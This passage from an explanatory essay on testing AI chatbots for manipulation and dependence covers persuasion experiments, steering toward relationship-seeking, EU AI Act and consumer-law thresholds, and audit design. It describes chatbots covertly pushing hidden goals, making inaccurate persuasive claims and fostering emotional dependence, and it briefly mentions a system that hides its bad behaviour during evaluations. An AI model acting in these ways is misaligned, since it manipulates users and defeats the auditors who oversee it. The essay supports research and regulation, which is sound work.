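| Honest advocate | 50% | Against the cards: the effect of conversation. Against the neutral chatbot: the effect of open argument |
| Hidden advocate | 53% | Against the honest advocate: the effect of concealing the goal |
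| Hidden advocate using cues | 54% | Against the hidden advocate: the effect of the cues |

A company that compared the last row with the cards would report 19 points of manipulation, even though 15 of them came from honest argument in a conversation. But reliably detecting the 4-point difference between the honest advocate and the hidden one that uses cues would take about 2,450 people in each group, all initially opposed. The honest advocate must also have the same facts as the hidden one, or the experiment will measure the quality of the arguments.

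DeepMind's researchers built a neutral helper, but only for conversations with simulated users. The judge found cues in 1.9% of the helper's replies. This is a useful check on the judge, but it can't show how real people would have responded.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a neutral chatbot, which tried to help people, with two that had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. One of those two was also given a set of psychological tactics. The 233 participants imagined making purchases or handling emotional problems, and rated one good option and three harmful ones before and after asking a chatbot for advice. In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 13% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42% with the hidden goal alone and 42% with the added tactics. In the financial scenarios, the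 figures were 28%, 61% and 60% according to the paper's results section, but the abstract gives the first two as 36% and 62%.

Here too, extra tactics added little or nothing, and they may have been easier to spot. In the financial scenarios, 29% of people who used the chatbot with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the chatbot with only a hidden goal. This is weak evidence because each group had only around 40 people, so the difference is between 11 people and 5.

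In the financial scenarios, the helpful chatbot used as a baseline moved people towards the best option in 32% of cases. The difference between its results and those of the manipulative chatbots therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. Adding a group that received no advice would separate the two effects.

An average shift can also mislead when it is absolute, meaning that it counts movement in either direction. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studied chatbots with hidden incentives in everyday advice, repeated its GPT-4o experiment on 115 people with Gemini 2.5 Flash and found almost the same average absolute shift, 15.8 points against 15.7. People who gave careless answers twice would also show a sizeable absolute shift, so it is more useful to know how far people moved towards the chatbot's goal.

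### When inaccurate facts are manipulative

Even if facts persuade best, persuasive chatbots may not be mostly engaged in rational persuasion, because many of the facts they present can be wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That is nine or ten inaccurate claims in a conversation lasting several minutes, which is more than anyone could check while chatting.

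Strategies that used more claims persuaded more, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The strategies were randomly assigned but the number of claims wasn't, so part of this association may be due to something else fact-heavy replies have in common, such as sounding expert.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, and it persuaded people no better than it did with the ordinary information instruction. This was a weak test because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better test would correct the false claims in a randomly chosen half of the conversations before people saw them, while keeping the number of claims the same.

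Whether such persuasion is manipulation depends on the definition. If manipulation means inducing a mistake, a false figure that changes someone's mind counts. On Klenk's account, the persuasion is manipulation if the company never cared whether the claims were accurate. Under the process definition in DeepMind's study, an innocent error doesn't count.

An investigator can test whether a chatbot's false claims are ordinary errors or manipulation. Suppose a chatbot arguing for a new railway understates its cost. She can ask the same model about the cost many times without giving it a side to argue. If it gives the right figure 95 times in 100 when neutral and 60 times in 100 when arguing for the railway, the goal of arguing for the railway is causing the extra errors. She can then check the direction of the errors. Random errors should overstate the cost about as often as they understate it.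 If nearly all the errors understate it, it is reasonable to call the result manipulation, whether or not anybody told the model to lie. Finally, she can show the correct figures to a random half of the participants and see how many change their minds back.

### From the survey to ordinary use

Participants in most of these experiments were paid to discuss a topic that the researchers had chosen. In ordinary life, people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets, so a chatbot designed to persuade them needs an opportunity to raise its topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much difference this makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

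Researchers built a chatbot service running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The rest used the normal version. At the end, some of the voters who had used the normal version had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

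Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. For a proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, that means support changed by about 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation.

Much of the reason is that people rarely saw the covert arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. Correcting for this, in the same way as for people who don't use their assigned feed, doubles the effect to 0.068, which is still small. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

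The comparison somewhat overstates the open conversation's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, while many of the covert arguments were already weeks old when their effect was measured. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be four times as large as the covert campaign's.

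People with the covert version were also slightly more likely to say that the service was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or continue with it. They still sent about as many messages as everyone else. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that covert persuasion has a commercial cost.

The result is reassuring about one threat, a company that quietly changes a chatbot's instructions to shift opinion on a single policy. But a determined company might try harder than the researchers, who told the model to be restrained and didn't train it to persuade. The result is also less informative about chatbots that sell things, because customers in a shop raise the subject themselves. This gives the chatbot an opening in every conversation, as it did in the bookshop run by Salvi and colleagues.

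One of their side experiments included a comparison that DeepMind's lacked. Before the main experiment, participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view of its pros and cons. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, a difference that comes from the slant because both groups had a conversation. Three weeks later, 0.101 standard deviations of that difference remained.

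### Why short experiments miss dependence

A person depends on a chatbot when she feels driven to keep using it, or distressed without it, beyond any pleasure or benefit she gets from it. A twenty-minute experiment cannot detect dependence, because participants don't have time to form a habit, miss the chatbot or stop calling a friend. A short experiment may even favour the design that causes dependence.

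Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, an adjustable change to a model's internal activity, to make versions of Llama-3.1-70B that acted anywhere from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They then randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

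In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, so a company that chose between versions after one session would pick a relationship-seeking one. By the twentieth session, the engagement gap had shrunk to 4 points. The sadness people reported at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and that difference widened over the month.

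After the month, people who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation and answered the same question a month later. The difference there was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the long or short trial, but the contrast is what one would expect if the effect depends on repeated conversations.

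For most people the effect was mild. About 23% showed the worrying pattern of wanting the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the researchers place the typical model released in 2025 not far below that level of warmth.

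An earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab shows how hard such studies are to interpret. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. By the end, people on average felt slightly less lonely but spent less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

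Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, but the researchers didn't randomise how long people used it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. People who used the voice versions seemed less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent. This adjustment is a problem because the expressive voice itself kept people talking for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), so comparing people who spent equal time no longer compares random groups. Someone who types for 10 minutes a day may be unusually keen, while someone who spends 10 minutes with an expressive voice may just have been drawn in by it.

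### Taking the chatbot away

Those trials gave people a chatbot, but researchers can also take chatbots away from people who already use them, as economists have done with social media. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Those who stopped for two weeks became about 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, though only 442 people answered that survey.

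Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. Asking other people less often is a drawback of using a chatbot, but it isn't manipulation, because a perfectly honest chatbot would have the same effect. Participants knew which group they were in, and all had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so they may have been more likely than most people to notice the benefits of going without it.

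A stronger test of dependence would combine the two designs. Researchers could give people either a warm or a plain version of a chatbot for three months, then block it for a random half of each group for a week. They would record how many people try to get around the block, how they sleep and whom they talk to instead. Some distress would be weak evidence of dependence, since people also miss useful tools such as map apps. But if those who lose the warm version suffer more than those who lose an equally useful plain one, the warmth is responsible. Researchers could also borrow a question from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which asked people before and after 28 days whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, a human or both.

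Dropout is a bigger problem in longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 answered. If the users who had grown most attached to their companions were the most willing to answer, the survey would make attachment look more common than it is. The researchers corrected for dropout statistically, but they didn't randomly assign anyone, so the study can't show that the companions caused the changes it found.

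### What carries over to newer models

Most of these figures come from tests of models that companies have since replaced. DeepMind's figures are for Gemini 3 Pro. The newest models Hackenburg and colleagues tested were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and early 2025 versions of GPT-4o, and the OpenAI and MIT trial used GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues used a model far smaller than the leading ones at the time.

Experiments suggest that later models can still persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 16,000 conversations and found that they changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. Its control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics, which is a fairer baseline than no conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026)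 found that persuasiveness varied among four leading models from late 2025, with Grok 4 the least persuasive.

A test of one version of a model is weak evidence about the next, even when both have the same name. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted people's views 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and that the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. They attribute this to OpenAI's further training, since the two versions were thought to be the same size.

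Google DeepMind's results first appeared in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for testing its models for harmful manipulation. Readers judging a newer model can check whether its safety report includes the same evaluations with the same comparison group. If a company replaced the focus-group reviews on the health cards with something more persuasive, its next model would appear safer even if it manipulated people as effectively as the previous one.

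## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and who should gather it

An experiment showing that a new model persuades people less than the old one may be enough evidence for a company choosing between the two. A regulator who wants to fine the company needs more, because the law requires proof of particular facts. Most experiments on manipulation establish only one or two of them.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

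Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* list four conditions, and a case has to meet all of them:

- Somebody has put the AI system on the market or into use.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
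- The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The resulting decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision, and from the decision to the harm. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum counts this as a fifth condition and considers the threshold high and partly subjective.

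The ban doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. The Commission accepts, citing Carroll and colleagues, that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training text, and adds that it can also learn them by gaming human feedback. The ban covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so an investigator doesn't have to show that a tactic was hidden. However, a company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions.

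The distortion has to be substantial. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider the effect on particular individuals when the system personalises its messages. They needn't prove that anyone's behaviour has already changed if there is enough evidence that it is likely to.

Harm is probably the hardest condition to meet. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on each individual always has to be material and significant, which suggests that a regulator can't add up trivial effects on millions of people. A companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent could fall within the ban if the dependence is likely to lead to harm such as suicidal behaviour, but an app that merely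 keeps them engaged is outside it.

National authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum describes their supervision as highly fragmented and decentralised, so authorities in two countries might at first disagree about the same chatbot. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban don't bind these authorities, and *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

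### Consumer law and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a misleading practice is unlawful if it is likely to change an average consumer's commercial decision, even if it causes no significant harm. Judges decide how a typical consumer would react, and the European Commission encourages them to use behavioural research.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which it announced in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). Article 10 would forbid traders to run an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A blacklist would also ban some designs in all circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten, including fake notifications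 and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. An investigator would have to show only that a company used a blacklisted design, not that the design worked.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also states that continuing to use a service is a commercial decision. A feed or companion app could therefore break consumer law by keeping people using it against their interests, even if they bought nothing.

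The main requirement for autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions would be an off switch. The Commission considered having companies turn such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt their business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, worries that companies will use the switch as a defence against accusations of manipulation. An investigator could test that defence by turning autoplay on for a random half of new users and off for the rest. If nearly everyone keeps the setting they started with, leaving autoplay on is poor evidence that people want it.

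The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The new law would apply 12 months after entering into force, so for now investigators have to use the existing directive.

### Thresholds for general-purpose models

The AI Act also places duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. They can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they have to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It sets no numerical limit, and leaves each company to define its own levels of risk and explain which it will accept.

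Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one would reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it, although in the company's finance experiment more than 60% of the people who began on the opposite side to the model changed sides. The experiment doesn't contradict that conclusion, because moving imaginary money between invented funds doesn't demonstrate severe harm. But the framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or "severe", so an outsider can't tell what result would have crossed the threshold.

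### Three findings, judged by each rule

Suppose investigators have run three randomised experiments. In one, a feed moves its users' political opinions by 0.1 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed. In another, an AI-written advertisement raises the share of people who buy a pair of shoes from 1.0% to 1.2%, but when a correction is added, the share stays at 1.0%. In the third, a chatbot uses manipulative cues in 30% of its replies, yet people who talk to it make the same choices as people who talk to an honest chatbot.

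| Finding | AI Act, Article 5 | Code of practice and Google DeepMind's threshold | EU consumer law | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed moves opinions | Not met: nobody has shown a banned technique, a distorted decision or significant harm | Usually don't apply, because most ranking systems aren't general-purpose models | Not met: a political opinion isn't a commercial decision | Whether the posts were true, who moved most, what they did as a result |
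| Advertisement loses its lift | Technique and distorted decision probably met, harm not met | Threshold not met: no severe harm | Probably met, if the claim is false | Proof that the claim is false, what buyers believed, what they lost |
| Chatbot uses cues without effect | Technique probably met, distorted decision and harm not shown | Threshold not met, but a company following the code still has to assess the risk | Doubtful now, but the proposed blacklist might cover the tactic | Effects on vulnerable users, over months, and on important decisions |

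The feed's effect would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 54% of it. This small average shift of 0.1 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by a full standard deviation. In the second case, other things being equal, opinions would be about 4% more spread out than in the control group, which a large experiment could detect. Even then, significant harm would be hard to show. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that political targeting can affect citizens significantly without causing significant harm in the Act's sense. The finding may matter more under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate and is the basis of the TikTok and Meta cases.

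The advertisement provides the best evidence of manipulation, although almost a third of the original lift could remain. With 200,000 people in each group, the 95% interval for the remaining lift runs from about −0.06 to 0.06 percentage points. Whether the advertisement breaks Article 5 depends mainly on what it sells. A misleading claim about shoes costs the buyer perhaps $150, but the same experiment on an advertisement for a ruinous loan could support a finding of significant harm.

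The chatbot's null result doesn't rule out a large effect on a small share of users. With 1,200 people in each group and about half of them choosing the promoted option, the confidence interval runs from −4 to 4 percentage points. If the chatbot changed the choices of a vulnerable 2% of users by 40 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 0.8 points, and this experiment would almost certainly miss it. Article 5 covers techniques that aim to distort behaviour as well as those that succeed, so the regulator could still pursue the case, but it would need other evidence that significant harm was likely.

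### Ruling out other explanations

A large, well-measured effect may not be manipulation, because people may have learned something true from the feed and been glad to know it. To check, the investigator can give a random part of the control group the same facts in a plain list. If their opinions shift as much as those of the feed's users, the facts probably explain the change. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an essay about the draft law, distinguishes informing people from briefly altering their mood and from reshaping their preferences, but an investigator can't use a company's logs to tell which of these happened.

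People also respond to novelty. Suppose a redesigned companion app lengthens conversations by 12 minutes in its first week, 5 in the third and 1 in the eighth. Users probably talked longer at first because they were curious about the redesign. An investigator who stopped after a week would overstate the lasting effect twelvefold. The investigator should report each week separately and check whether people who never saw the old version behave the same way.

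If people annoyed by a pushy chatbot leave an experiment early and the investigator analyses only those who finish, selection can distort the results, as it does in feed experiments.

Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find, which is easy if they rate a policy, listen to a chatbot praise it and then rate it again. The investigator can measure how much this matters by telling a random third of participants that she expects ratings to rise, another third that she expects them to fall, and the rest nothing. If these hints move ratings by 1 point and the chatbot moves them by 10, a wish to please explains little of the result. She would have to explain the false hints to participants afterwards.

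If the investigator tests many outcomes, some results will look significant by chance. Each result has a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no effect. A simple correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of outcomes tested. If the smallest p-value among 12 outcomes is 0.02, the corrected value is 0.24, which is weak evidence.

### Who can measure what

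| Who runs the test | What they can do best | What they usually can't do | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Test before release, randomise real users, examine logs and training rewards | Convince outsiders of a reassuring result | A damaging result may cost revenue |
| A paid auditor | Check the company's records and repeat its tests | Examine what the contract leaves out | The company chooses and pays the auditor |
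| A regulator | Demand documents, compare companies, impose penalties | Match the company's knowledge of its own system | Limited staff, and pressure from industry and politicians |
| Independent researchers | Choose awkward questions and publish the answers | Change the product or see most of its data | Small or unusual samples, and dependence on access |

There is a good case for companies running many of these tests. Only a company can compare two versions of a model before the public uses either, and it can withdraw the worse one the same day. Company researchers have also published unflattering results. In two studies that outsiders could not have done alone, Meta employees helped show how often A/B tests compare different audiences, and Anthropic employees helped measure how often conversations with Claude risked leaving users with false beliefs.

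Reassuring results deserve more suspicion, because the usual statistical threshold limits false alarms but does little to prevent a study from missing a real effect. Suppose an app's guilt trips increase unwanted use by 0.2 standard deviations. An experiment with 100 people in each group has only about a 29% chance of detecting this, while one with 1,000 in each has a 99% chance. A company that earns money from the guilt trips could run the small experiment and truthfully report that it found no significant effect.

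To prevent this, the company and an outside body could agree beforehand on the largest effect they would accept, and pass the product only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 0.1 standard deviations and the product were harmless, the company would need about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of passing. A smaller test would lower that chance. The company should also register every test in advance, so that it can't run five and publish only the one with the smallest effect.

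Some campaigners want the law to make companies supply the evidence. Before the Digital Fairness Act proposal appeared, BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, called for businesses to prove that they comply once consumers signal possible misconduct. The DSA Observatory's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommended requiring traders to show that their designs don't exploit vulnerability. This would put the burden of producing evidence on whoever holds the data, but it would also give companies a stronger incentive to find reassuring answers, so someone independent would have to set the limit and check the analysis.

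Paid auditors can provide part of that check. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. However, announced tests can miss an AI system's bad behaviour. The Commission's guidelines on Article 5 of the AI Act describe a system that learns to recognise evaluations and suspends its bad behaviour until they end. Auditors should therefore compare results from announced tests with a random sample of ordinary use.

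### Researchers' right to data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives independent researchers a legal way to obtain a platform's internal data. A national regulator first checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, can protect the data and will publish their results free of charge. Their project must help people understand or reduce systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections or mental health. A platform can object that a request would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide the data.

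Detailed rules that took effect in October 2025 mention product test results among the data that researchers might request. These results could reveal more than millions of posts. For example, they might show that a company tried a feed that people found easier to stop using, then dropped it because daily use fell.

Article 40 doesn't let researchers require a platform to run a new experiment, and it applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large. A companion app with a million users is too small to qualify. Platforms may also resist sharing data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers adequate access to public data.

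For a disputed product, the best arrangement is probably for the company to randomise its users and supply the logs, while outside researchers choose the questions, analyse the data and keep the right to publish without the company's approval. A regulator should be able to inspect the original records. The dispute over Meta's 2020 election experiments is a reason to include the dated list of ranking changes as well.

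### The ethics of manipulating people to study it

Researchers can't ethically inflict the significant harm that Article 5's ban requires, so they measure small losses and extrapolate to larger ones. Akbulut and colleagues argue, plausibly, that slight harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to society, but this gives a regulator little help with a ban that requires a significant effect on each person. Evidence of serious harm will more often come from complaints, medical records and people who already use the product.

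The safeguards in the study by Akbulut and colleagues are a reasonable minimum. A committee within Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Outside chairs help, but the committee is still part of a company testing its own model. The debriefing consisted of a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz on what participants had been told. The quiz can show that people understood the explanation, but they may understand that a chatbot misled them and still keep the opinion it gave them. Researchers should ask for people's opinions again after the debriefing, and once more a month later, and compare them with those of a group that was not manipulated.

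Telling people exactly what to expect would ruin the test, so researchers can ask for their consent on the understanding that they will learn the study's full purpose at the end and can then withdraw their data. If the product already uses the tactic, removing it for a random group adds no new harm. An independent monitor should have the power to stop the experiment early and give everyone the safer version if the difference between the groups is serious.

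Companies run product tests on people who have agreed to little more than the terms of service. The essay on the draft AI Act proposes requiring informed consent, and ethical review like that for medical research, for any experiment that materially alters behaviour. Taken literally, this could include trivial tests, such as changing the colour of a checkout button. But under current practice, a company can send a guilt-inducing message to a million people without ethical approval to see whether they stay longer, while a university researcher would normally need approval to study whether it upset 500 of them. A practical compromise would be to require outside review when a test uses a recognised manipulative cue or targets children or people in distress.

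### What to publish

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to judge how it could have gone wrong. Along with the specification written beforehand, a complete account should include:

- the exact version of the model or ranking system, its hidden instructions, the dates of the test and any changes made during it
- what each group saw, with sample messages and the baseline
- how many people the researchers invited, assigned, lost and analysed in each group
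- every outcome they measured, with raw counts and confidence intervals, including the outcomes that showed nothing
- the error rates of any model judge on the system it was judging
- separate results for vulnerable users, or a statement that the test included too few of them
- who paid, who could delay or block publication, and which earlier tests of the same question remain unpublished
- what participants knew at each stage, and whether the debriefing reversed the effect

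Akbulut and colleagues published their testing protocols and related materials, so other researchers can check the method on newer models. Publishing such materials can be risky, because instructions that make a chatbot manipulate volunteers would also work for a fraudster. Researchers can withhold the most effective instructions from the public and share them with vetted colleagues, as long as they disclose this.

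Many people will read only the summary, so it needs as much care as the method. For the invented chatbot, the summary "Our assistant does not manipulate users" would be false under several definitions and unproven under the rest. An accurate summary would be: "The assistant used manipulative cues in 30% of its replies. Any average effect on people's choices was probably smaller than 4 percentage points, and we did not test vulnerable users separately."
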